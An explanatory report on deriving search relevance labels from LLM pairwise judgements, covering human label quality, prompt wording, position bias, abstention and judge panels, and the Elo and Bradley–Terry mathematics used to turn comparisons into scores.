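# Relevance scores from LLM pairwise judgements and Elo ratings: how they are made and how far they can replace human labels

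## What relevance labels are for, and how comparisons can replace them

A relevance label is a grade, traditionally given by a human assessor, for how well a document answers a search query. Information retrieval researchers use these labels to compare search systems and to train the models that rank search results. Since 2023, many of them have asked large language models (LLMs) for the labels instead. An LLM can act as a pointwise judge, which grades one document at a time, or as a pairwise judge, which decides which of two documents better answers the query. A pairwise judge produces wins and losses, which researchers then have to convert into one score per document. They usually do this with a method for rating chess players and other competitors, either Elo, which adjusts ratings after each comparison, or one of two related statistical models, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone.

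Whether such scores can stand in for human labels depends partly on how good the human labels are.

### How a search system gets its score

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance labels for query-document pairs. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many later studies reuse the 2019 passage-ranking task, which Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*. Eleven groups submitted 37 runs to the task, where a run is the set of ranked lists that one system produces for all the queries.

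The collection holds 8.8 million short passages, so nobody could read all of them for every query. NIST used pooling instead. For each query the assessors read every passage that any run had placed in its top ten, then at least 100 more that a piece of software picked as likely to be relevant. They graded each passage from 0 to 3:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is about the query and gives the exact answer.
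- 2, highly relevant: there is some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: the passage is on topic without answering the query.
- 0, irrelevant.

NIST dropped queries with fewer than three relevant passages, and queries with so many that the assessors could not expect to find them all. That left 43 queries and 9,260 labels.

The main measure was nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result contributes its grade $G$, divided by a discount that grows with its rank $r$. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order:

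$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{G(d_r)}{\log_2(r+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{DCG@10\ of\ the\ ideal\ order}}$$

Suppose a query has one document graded 3, one graded 2, one graded 1, and the rest graded 0. A system returns documents with grades 2, 0, 3, 1, then only zeros. Its DCG@10 is 2/1 + 0 + 3/2 + 1/2.32 = 3.93. The ideal order 3, 2, 1 gives 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, so the system's nDCG@10 is 0.83. Swapping its first and third results would raise this to 0.93. Some evaluations replace the grade $G$ with $2^G-1$, which gives top grades more weight. The system's original order then scores 0.74.

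Each system's scores are averaged over the queries, and the systems are ranked by that average. In 2019 the passage runs ranged from 0.450 to 0.765, and the top two scored 0.7645 and 0.7632. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, scored 0.506 in its default form.

### Where human labels fall short

Human relevance labels take a lot of time and money. For TREC-8, in 1999, 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents for 50 queries. Judging them took over 700 hours and about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document, according to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023). The assessors were experienced, as most NIST assessors have historically been retired intelligence analysts, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020).

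The labels are also incomplete. Those 9,260 labels from 2019 cover about one in 41,000 of the possible pairs of query and passage, and nDCG normally counts an unlabelled passage as a zero. A new system therefore gets no credit for finding a good passage that nobody has labelled, a bias that *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) also points out. If the zero at rank two in the worked example were an unlabelled passage that deserved a 3, labelling it would raise the system's score from 0.83 to 0.92.

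Training data have even fewer labels, often just one positive passage per query. Developers then need negative examples, and they look for difficult ones that resemble a right answer. In *zELO*, Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025) report that the model they trained got worse when they made this search more sophisticated. They inspected the supposed negatives and found that, on average, these were more relevant than the passage a person had marked as correct. They observed this during development and did not run a controlled experiment to measure the effect.

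Coarse grades also make it hard to tell similar systems apart. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, scored 14 rerankers, which are models that reorder the candidates from an initial search. On 45.6% of the queries in NanoBEIR, a collection with yes/no labels, every reranker had a perfect nDCG@10, every reranker had a zero, or at least half of the pairs of rerankers were tied.

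### How far people agree with each other

Relevance is a matter of opinion. Assessors differ from each other, and the same assessor differs from one occasion to the next, as NIST's own teaching slides acknowledge. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of documents on which the two assessors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each assessor calls half the documents relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 76% gives a κ of 0.52.

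That value is also the human baseline in much of this literature. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite it as the agreement between two sets of yes/no labels on the TREC-6 collection. It may overstate how much human assessors agree on modern collections. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight retrieval researchers re-grade passages from the 2019 track, with two researchers per query. Their agreement with the original NIST grades had a κ of 0.28 to 0.31 on yes/no labels and 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades.

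Part of the reason is that TREC-6 queries came with a written description of what the searcher wanted, and the 2019 queries did not. For the query "dog day afternoon meaning", an annotator has to guess whether the searcher means the phrase or the film. The sampling probably lowered the figures too, because the researchers re-graded everything originally graded 1 or higher but only some of the zeros, where people agree most easily. A fair baseline is therefore a κ of about 0.5 for yes/no labels with a clear statement of what the searcher wants, and nearer 0.3 for bare search-engine queries.

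For evaluation, the order of the systems matters more than any single grade. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite order. With 37 runs there are 666 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 33 pairs are in opposite order.

Voorhees (1998) found that system rankings stayed very similar when NIST swapped one assessor's labels for another's, even though the labels differed substantially. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite her τ of 0.896 for TREC-6 and propose 0.9 as a minimum standard for LLM labels. NIST also reported a mean τ of 0.938 across different sets of human labels. Parry and colleagues got 0.897 when they mixed the old and new grades, and 0.879 from the new annotators alone.

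People can disagree a lot about documents but little about systems, mostly because one assessor's quirks help some systems on one query and hurt them on the next, so the effects average out. This only works if the disagreements have no common direction. A central objection to LLM labels from Faggioli and colleagues is that a model might differ from people systematically, and such differences do change evaluations. Low agreement on documents (κ) with high agreement on system rankings (τ) is therefore reassuring between two people, but less so between a person and a model that may favour a certain kind of text every time.

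A high τ can also be too easy to get. Craswell and colleagues warn that TREC submissions usually include some very good runs and some very poor ones, which any sensible labels will separate, so they also report the largest drop in rank for any single run. Under the new grades collected by Parry and colleagues, the systems whose ranks changed most were those built on LLMs or trained to imitate them, which are the systems people now most want to compare. The same study scored the new annotators' ordering against the original labels, as if the annotators were search systems, and found an nDCG@10 of about 0.81. The best rerankers already scored 0.78 to 0.80, and a system that scored much higher than the annotators might only be learning one assessor's preferences.

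### From comparisons to labels

The search engineer Doug Turnbull argues that people are less likely to make mistakes when choosing the better of two results than when grading one from 1 to 5. He says choosing is also often quicker and picks up differences too fine for a five-point scale. But there are many more pairs than documents (45 pairs for 10 documents, 11,175 for 150), and the standard metrics need a single score for each document.

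In *SABER-Math*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark this way for finding mathematics problems related to a given one. Their procedure illustrates the usual steps in order.

1. **Candidate documents.** From 283,000 problems with solutions they chose 1,000 as queries and picked 150 candidates for each, using shared topics and similar wording in short summaries of the solutions.
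2. **Pair selection.** A Swiss tournament decided who met whom. The first round paired candidates at random, and each later round paired those with similar numbers of wins that had not met before. Twenty rounds come to 1,500 comparisons per query, about 13% of all the pairs.
3. **LLM judgement.** GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read the query problem and two candidates, all with their solutions, and chose the more relevant candidate.
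4. **Aggregation.** For each query, a Bradley–Terry model found the scores that best explained the wins and losses.
5. **Conversion to labels.** A linear rescaling put the scores on a range from 0 to 5, and these took the place of human grades in nDCG@10.
6. **Validation.** The team compared the judgements with human annotations. They also checked whether the systems that did well on the benchmark did well at another task, finding a reworded copy of a problem among 71,000 documents. The two system orders had a rank correlation of 0.96 (Spearman's ρ, which like τ runs from −1 to 1).

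The copy-finding test provides evidence about the order of the systems, but little about whether any particular document deserved its score. The first step limits which documents get scored, as pooling does for human labels. All 150 candidates get a score, so no document in the set is left unread, but a system gets no credit for finding a good problem outside it. Georgiev and colleagues accept this limit and test only how well systems reorder the candidates.

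### Rating documents and rating systems

The same mathematics can also rate systems rather than documents, and the two uses are easy to confuse. To rate systems, an evaluator asks which of two systems gave the better answer to a query, then combines the results over many queries into one rating per system. Chatbot leaderboards work this way.

*REANIMATOR* (2025) compares six search configurations for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search. Each configuration supplied five answers on each of 50 topics. Leaving out matches between answers from the same configuration, there were 375 comparisons per topic and 18,750 in all. Every competitor started at an Elo rating of 1500, and the configurations that included tables from the source papers came out ahead.

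The ratings are based on very different amounts of evidence. Those 18,750 comparisons cover only 15 pairs of configurations, so each pair was compared 1,250 times. In SABER-Math, each candidate is compared with 20 opponents, once each. A system's rating also carries over from query to query, whereas a document's score applies to only one query, and the comparisons alone don't connect it to the scores for another.

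This report is about rating documents. Studies that rate systems or models are still useful where they test a shared part of the method, such as how match order affects Elo ratings or a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Their findings on how many comparisons are enough apply less directly to documents.

### How the method came about

Retrieval researchers collected human preferences between documents long before LLMs could supply them. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite work going back to a 2008 study by Ben Carterette and colleagues, and note that assessors agree with each other more on preferences than on grades. The obstacle was the number of pairs to judge. In 2021, Clarke and two co-authors published a sampling scheme that reduced the work to fewer than seven judgements per document, but people still had to make every judgement.

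The first LLM relevance labels, in 2023, were pointwise. Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 re-grade the pool of the 2021 deep learning track, 10,828 passages, for $111.90, or about one cent each, compared with 25 cents for a human judgement on a similar task. Agreement with NIST's labels was only fair (κ = 0.26 on yes/no labels), although the same run came first under both sets. Pairwise prompting appeared the same year, but to rank search results rather than label them. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (2025) describes a form in which the model estimates the probability that one document should come before another, and documents are ordered by their predicted win rate.

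Researchers brought the two lines of work together in 2025. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared LLM preferences with grades and other kinds of LLM label, scoring each document by the number of comparisons it won. That September, Pipitone and colleagues used comparisons to make training data for 112,000 queries with 100 documents each. They had several LLMs compare a sample of the pairs, used a Thurstone model to turn the preferences into scores, and trained a reranker to predict those scores. SABER-Math followed in June 2026 with an evaluation benchmark. In September 2026, Schmidt and colleagues added a set of yes/no questions about each document, intended to put the scores of different queries on one scale, and tested the result against the blind grades of 46 human annotators.

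Researchers still disagree about how far LLMs should replace human assessors. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* cites several studies in which LLM grades match or beat human accuracy, and others whose authors argue that LLM grades should never fully replace human labels as the ground truth of a test collection.

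## Asking a language model which of two documents is more relevant

Elo and Bradley–Terry scores are computed entirely from individual verdicts, each usually produced by one call to a language model. The wording of the prompt, the order of the two documents and the choice of model can all change the verdict.

### The prompt and the answer

A pairwise prompt usually contains a definition of relevance, the query, the two documents under neutral labels such as A and B, and an instruction on the answer format. It can be very short. In an experiment on furniture search, Turnbull gave a model a query such as "leather chairs" and two product names, and told it to answer only "LHS" or "RHS", for left-hand or right-hand side. The SABER-Math prompt was much longer because it included three problems and their solutions.

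Some evaluators ask the model to give reasons before its verdict. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had their judges write a brief justification and then a last line with A, B or a tie. A language model generates text in order, so a justification can only influence the verdict if it comes first.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict are expensive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, reasoning at low effort, with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgements and JEV about 4 cents. Their accuracy was within about two points when the evidence for a verdict was plain in the text, but JEV was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. The two judges differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison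 doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that a quick verdict is often enough for ordinary passages, while mathematics problems need a model that works through them.

The answer can take several forms. A forced choice allows only A or B. Evaluators can also allow ties, but models differ greatly in how often they use that option. In one comparison in *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems for materials research, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 36 ties in 50 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 5. A graded preference, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", collects more information per call, but two judges may use "much" differently, as they may in ordinary grading.

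The last option is to read the model's token probabilities. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B", the preference for A is

$$p(A)=\frac{P_A}{P_A+P_B}$$

A preference of 0.55 can then count for less than one of 0.99. Many commercial providers don't release these numbers, so Li and colleagues had the models state a probability in their answers instead.

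A model can assign a high probability to an incorrect verdict. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC deep learning tracks. On the 2019 passages, Qwen-3-8B gave its correct preferences an average probability of 0.974 and its incorrect ones 0.946. The gap was even smaller for the other three models.

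### How much the wording matters

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people with publications in information retrieval and 15 LLMs to write prompts for the same three tasks: yes/no labels, grades from 0 to 3, and pairwise choices. They dropped the unusable submissions, ran the remaining 72 prompts on GPT-4o and two small open models, and compared the results with NIST's labels from 2020 and 2021.

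With GPT-4o as the judge, the judgements matched the human order on 84.9% of pairs when LLMs wrote the prompts and 57.8% when people wrote them. The average κ on yes/no labels was 0.43 with the LLM-written prompts and 0.27 with the human-written ones, and on grades it was 0.22 with both. Pairwise agreement was lower with the small models, at 33% to 57%.

The 84.9% agreement and the κ of 0.43 don't show that comparison works better, because only κ allows for chance agreement. The pairwise test was also easier in one way, since it left out documents with equal human grades. But it was stricter in another, since the judge had to pick the better passage in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

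In Arabzadeh and Clarke's results for GPT-4o with human-written prompts, grades were less sensitive to wording than yes/no or pairwise judgements, although the paper concludes the opposite. The variance was 0.001 for grades, 0.098 for yes/no labels and 0.139 for pairwise choices. The pairwise figure is a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so some prompts must have done about as badly as coin flips, or worse. The variance for LLM-written pairwise prompts rounded to zero. A pairwise prompt from an expert can therefore fail badly, and it makes sense to try several on a few human-labelled pairs before paying for thousands of judgements.

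### Position bias

A judge may favour a document because it comes first or second in the prompt. Researchers measure this with the flip rate and the net bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different winner when the documents swap places. The net bias is how far the first position's share of wins, counted over both orders, is from 50%. A judge whose flips favour the first position as often as the second has no net bias, even if its flip rate is high.

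Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. Among 21 judges, the net bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. For the 16 judges with flip rates, the median was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. Qwen 3 8B also repeated its own verdicts most reliably, so a test that only reran the same prompt would have rated it highly.

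The strongest recent models flip their verdict much less often when the two answers swap places. Li and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of better and worse chatbot answers, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench. They counted a failed output as a flip.

| Judge | Flip rate, RewardBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% |
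| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.9% |

How often a model changes its judgement when the two texts are swapped depends heavily on the material. Han and Kim used chatbot answers that real users had voted on, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same judgement in both orders on 89.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, on 78.5%. On search passages, the small models that Yu and colleagues tested changed their judgement on 24% to 45% of pairs.

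*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that position bias depends heavily on how close the two items are in quality and only slightly on their length. In an extreme case, a benchmark by @LechMazur (2026) used two lightly edited versions of the same story, and the median model flipped its choice when the order was swapped on 45% of the pairs on which it had a preference. Swiss tournaments deliberately pair documents with similar records, so a flip rate measured on random pairs will probably be too low for the later rounds.

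The direction of position bias is hard to predict. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently preferred one position on a set of text summaries, it almost always chose the second item. GPT-4.1 mini mostly favoured the first answer in the tests by Li and colleagues, and Qwen3 32B leaned towards the first on RewardBench and the second on JudgeBench. A single fixed adjustment therefore can't correct for position bias across models and datasets.

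### Random order or both orders

To counter the effect of document order, evaluators commonly either randomize the order of each pair or judge every pair in both orders and count contradictory judgements as a tie.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, a person has graded one document in each pair higher than the other. A forced-choice judge sees each pair in both orders. It picks the better document both times in 56 pairs and the worse document both times in 8. In the other 36 its choice depends on the order, and it picks whichever document comes first in 30 pairs and whichever comes second in 6. The 56, 8 and 36 are close to what Yu and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B on the 2019 passages, but the split into 30 and 6 is invented. The example also assumes that an existing search engine ranks the better document higher in two thirds of all the pairs, including two thirds of the 30 and two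 thirds of the 6.

| Method | Calls | Right | Wrong | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, search engine's order | 100 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| One call, random order (on average) | 100 | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Both orders, contradiction counts as a tie | 200 | 56 | 8 | 36 |

Keeping the search engine's order gives the most correct verdicts because, in 30 of the 36 unstable pairs, the winner is the document that the engine had ranked higher. Labels made this way would therefore favour that engine over any new system. Random order removes this advantage without extra model calls, but it leaves each unstable verdict to chance.

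Judging both orders reduces the wrong verdicts from 26 to 8 but takes twice as many calls. This drop overstates the improvement, because rating models usually count a tie as half a win for each side. The better documents therefore get 56 + 18 = 74 wins, the same as the average under random order. The second call removes the random variation from the 36 unstable pairs but doesn't change the results for the other 64. An evaluator could instead use those 100 extra calls to judge new pairs. The 8 pairs where the judge prefers the worse document in both orders stay wrong under every method.

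With probabilities, the evaluator can average the two orders instead of declaring a tie. If $p_1(x,y)$ is the probability that the judge picks the first document when it sees $x$ and then $y$, Li and colleagues use

$$\bar p(A)=\tfrac12\left[p_1(A,B)+1-p_1(B,A)\right]$$

Suppose the judge picks A with probability 0.95 when A comes first, and B with probability 0.80 when B comes first. The average probability for A is (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575, which is a slight preference for A, whereas the tie rule would record no preference. Li and colleagues recommend averaging mainly for robustness, and found that it made little difference to accuracy. GPT-6 gained 0.2 points, and after correction for the number of judges tested, the only significant gain was 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash on JudgeBench.

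It may be possible to make the second call only when it is needed. For JEV, it could be limited to pairs where the first answer had a probability below 0.9, which accounted for 92 of its 95 flips. This would not work for Gemini 3 Flash, which made 98 of its 152 flips at 0.9 or above. Nor would it work for the small models in the study by Yu and colleagues, which gave their answers a probability above 95% in both orders on about three quarters of the pairs where their two answers conflicted. For models whose internals are open, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations during the first call whether the verdict would flip. The classifier did better than a baseline without activations for all four judges tested.

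### Letting the judge abstain

Turnbull tested double-checking and an "I don't know" option on 1,000 pairs of products from WANDS, a public dataset from the furniture retailer Wayfair. He used Qwen 2.5, a small model running on his own computer, and counted an answer as right if human raters had given the chosen product the higher grade. In the second version of the prompt, he told the model to answer "Neither" unless it had compelling evidence.

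| Prompt | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 75.1% right, 100% of pairs covered | 88.0% right, 65.8% covered |
| "Neither" allowed | 85.4% right, 17.1% covered | 90.8% right, 11.9% covered |

Swapping the order and allowing "Neither" both raised precision and lowered coverage, but swapping the order gave higher precision on almost four times as many pairs. The model's stated doubt was a poor indicator of which verdicts were unreliable, though a prompt that pushed it less towards "Neither" might have worked better.

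Turnbull's numbers also fit the coin-flip account. With both orders, about 579 verdicts were right and 342 pairs got no verdict. If a single call is right on half of those 342, it should be right on 750 pairs in all, and he measured 751.

When the model abstains, the pairs that drop out are mostly the close ones, and a document that loses most of its comparisons this way gets a score based on only a few judgements. Precision doesn't measure this problem. Recording the pair as a tie at least keeps the information that the two documents are hard to separate.

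### Several judges, or a smaller one

Evaluators can also combine the judgements of several models, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of pairs, compared with 20% if all three are wrong on the same pairs.

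Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had voted. Three cheap models from different companies all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the pairs where each had a preference, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Some of this gap must come from the users' votes, since each pair had only one vote and a careless vote makes every good judge look wrong at once. But the majority vote of the five models also ranked the chatbots no better than the best single judges (τ = 0.78 against 0.89). One of the five, GPT-6 Luna, reached only 0.17 by itself. A panel protects an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is bad, but an evaluator with a few human labels can identify that judge and drop it.

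Another way to save money is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The evaluator runs the expensive judge, or a panel, on a sample of pairs, trains the small model to reproduce the verdicts or probabilities, and then uses it to judge the remaining pairs. Pipitone and colleagues trained their reranker in a similar way, but it learned the final scores and so reads one document at a time. A small model trained this way tends to copy the consistent mistakes of the judge or panel, including any position bias left in the training verdicts.

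*Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* trained a system to reproduce the ranking that a pairwise judge would give after comparing all of the top 1,000 documents. The system learned which pairs to send to the LLM and how to combine the answers with the original search ranking. It came close to the full procedure's nDCG with a fraction of the LLM calls, and its training needed no human labels.

Li and colleagues combined the two judges, accepting JEV's judgement when its averaged probability was at least 0.9 and sending the other pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The saving was smaller on the hard JudgeBench pairs, 65% of which still had to go to GPT-6.

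### Is comparing easier than grading?

The usual reason for the extra work is that LLMs judge relative relevance better than absolute relevance. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* treats this as established and cites several ranking experiments, but more recent evidence is much less favourable.

Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, point out that many of the early experiments gave the pointwise judge only two grades, relevant or not. They compared pointwise scoring on scales of up to 11 points with listwise ranking, in which a model reads several documents at once and returns them in order of relevance. They used four LLMs and ten public datasets. GPT-4o's average nDCG@10 across the datasets was 0.527 with two grades, 0.571 with eleven, and 0.585 with listwise ranking, so the finer scale closed about three quarters of the gap between two grades and listwise ranking.

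Across all four models, listwise ranking was significantly better than 11-point grading in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and it used about 3.4 times as many tokens. However, it did better for every model on two private datasets of tax and accounting questions, though mostly by a small margin. That result is more credible because the models could not have seen those labels in training.

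Godfrey and colleagues also tested labels, which matter more here than rankings. They had the listwise judge score each document as well as rank it, and measured how well the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents. Seeing other documents significantly improved the scores in 10 of the 40 combinations. In 17, both versions of the listwise method made the scores significantly worse. These results don't test pairwise comparison directly, but they are evidence against the general claim that relative judgements are better.

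Huang and Zhou (2026) tested Elo ratings directly on peer review in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR from their titles and abstracts. In one condition, it graded each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, about ten comparisons per paper, and they converted the results into Elo ratings. The two methods matched human reviewers' scores about equally well, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.42 for the grades and 0.41 for the Elo ratings.

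The two methods differed greatly in where they put the scores. The model gave 97% of papers a grade between 6 and 8, while the human average was 5.2. With 6 as the threshold for acceptance, grading rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, and Elo rejected 66.4%. Huang and Zhou then used all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's threshold to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers did, and Elo's advantage disappeared. Agreement with the reviewers' decisions was κ = 0.11 for grades and 0.08 for Elo. Part of Elo's original advantage came from rescaling, because Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the range from 1 to 10 but did not rescale the grades.

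Comparison produces finer distinctions than direct grading, which gave 87 of the 232 papers the same top score and so could not identify the best 20. Repeated grading can also help. When Huang and Zhou averaged five grades for each paper, which took as many calls as the Elo ratings, the correlation rose to 0.48.

The test used one fairly weak model to judge papers, not search results, and Huang and Zhou acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry fit would have used the comparisons better than Elo updates. Even so, anyone who plans to pay for comparisons should first try the cheaper alternative of running a fine-grained grading prompt several times, with the same total number of calls, and rescaling the grades.

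## Turning comparisons into scores: Elo, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone

Elo, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone turn a judge's pairwise verdicts into scores that account for the strength of each document's opponents. Simply counting wins can favour documents that faced weak opponents. All three methods give each document a single score and assume that the chance of one document beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same curve to turn that difference into a probability, but they estimate the scores differently. Thurstone uses a slightly different curve.

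### The Elo update

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his system in 1959 to rate chess players. Every document starts with the same rating, say 1000. Before each comparison, the two current ratings give an expected result for document A:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. After the comparison, A's rating changes in proportion to how surprising the result was:

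$$R_A'=R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average rating stays the same. The constant $K$ sets how far a single result can move a rating. With $K=32$, a document gains 16 points for beating an equally rated document, 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower, and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

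Each Elo update uses the current ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose documents A, B and C all start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and the judge prefers A to B and B to C.

| Order of the results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, then B beats C | 1016.0 | 1000.7 | 983.3 |
| B beats C, then A beats B | 1016.7 | 999.3 | 984.0 |

If B loses to A first, it has 984 points when it faces C. Its win is then mildly surprising, so it gains 16.7 points, slightly more than the 16 it lost. If B beats C first, it has 1016 points when it loses to A, and its rating drops by 16.7 points.

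A difference of 1.5 points is harmless, but the order of comparisons can have a much larger effect. Suppose a judge compares documents A and B ten times and each wins five. If A loses the first five and wins the last five, it finishes 50 points ahead, which corresponds to a 57% chance of beating B. If the order is reversed, B finishes 50 points ahead. This happens because Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for documents, whose text stays the same.

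### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses all the comparisons at once. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If document $i$ has score $s_i$, then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j},\qquad \pi_i=e^{s_i}$$

This is the Elo curve in different units. The difference $s_i-s_j$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$, measured in logits. One logit equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points.

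To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the observed results most likely. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it maximises the log-likelihood

$$\log L(s)=\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is a sum with one term per comparison, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. Its slope with respect to a document's score is the number of comparisons the document won minus its expected number of wins under the model. The slope is zero at the maximum, so each document's expected wins equal its actual wins there.

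Suppose a panel of judges compares each pair of three documents 100 times. A beats B in 75% of the comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and A beats C in 90%, so the odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the model fits these results exactly. The gap between A and B is $\ln 3$ ≈ 1.10 logits, or 191 Elo points, and the gap between B and C is the same. With the average set at 1000, A has 1191 points, B has 1000 and C has 809.

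Real win rates rarely multiply this neatly. If A had beaten C only 75% of the time, no set of scores could match all three rates. The best fit would then give A a 68% chance against B and an 82% chance against C. Neither matches the observed 75%, but together they predict the 150 wins that A actually had.

For more than two documents there is usually no formula for the scores, so programs approach them step by step. Zermelo's method starts with all the strengths $\pi_i$ equal and repeatedly applies

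$$\pi_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

In the first example, one round gives strengths of 1.65, 1 and 0.35, and further rounds move them towards the correct ratios of 3 to 1 to ⅓. Newman (2022) rearranged this formula in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* to reach the same answer faster. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the new version took 12 rounds on average instead of 1,270. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also favours Newman's version. Either method is fast enough for a single query with 100 documents, but the time saved adds up over thousands of queries.

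### Elo as an approximate Bradley–Terry fit

An Elo update moves the ratings one step towards a better Bradley–Terry fit, using only the latest result. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent in machine learning. For a single comparison, the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with respect to A's score is $S_A-E_A$, the same quantity that appears in the Elo update. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the update this way.

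Elo's step size never shrinks, so the ratings never settle. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) credits Aldous (2017) with proving that, over a long series of matches, Elo ratings approach a stable probability distribution, within which individual ratings keep moving. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) showed that the centre of this distribution is generally slightly off the true scores. Their upper limits on this bias and on the random variation are both proportional to the step size. They also proved that the average of the ratings over time comes close to the true scores, given enough matches and if the averaging starts only after an initial period. A document with 20 comparisons may never get past that period.

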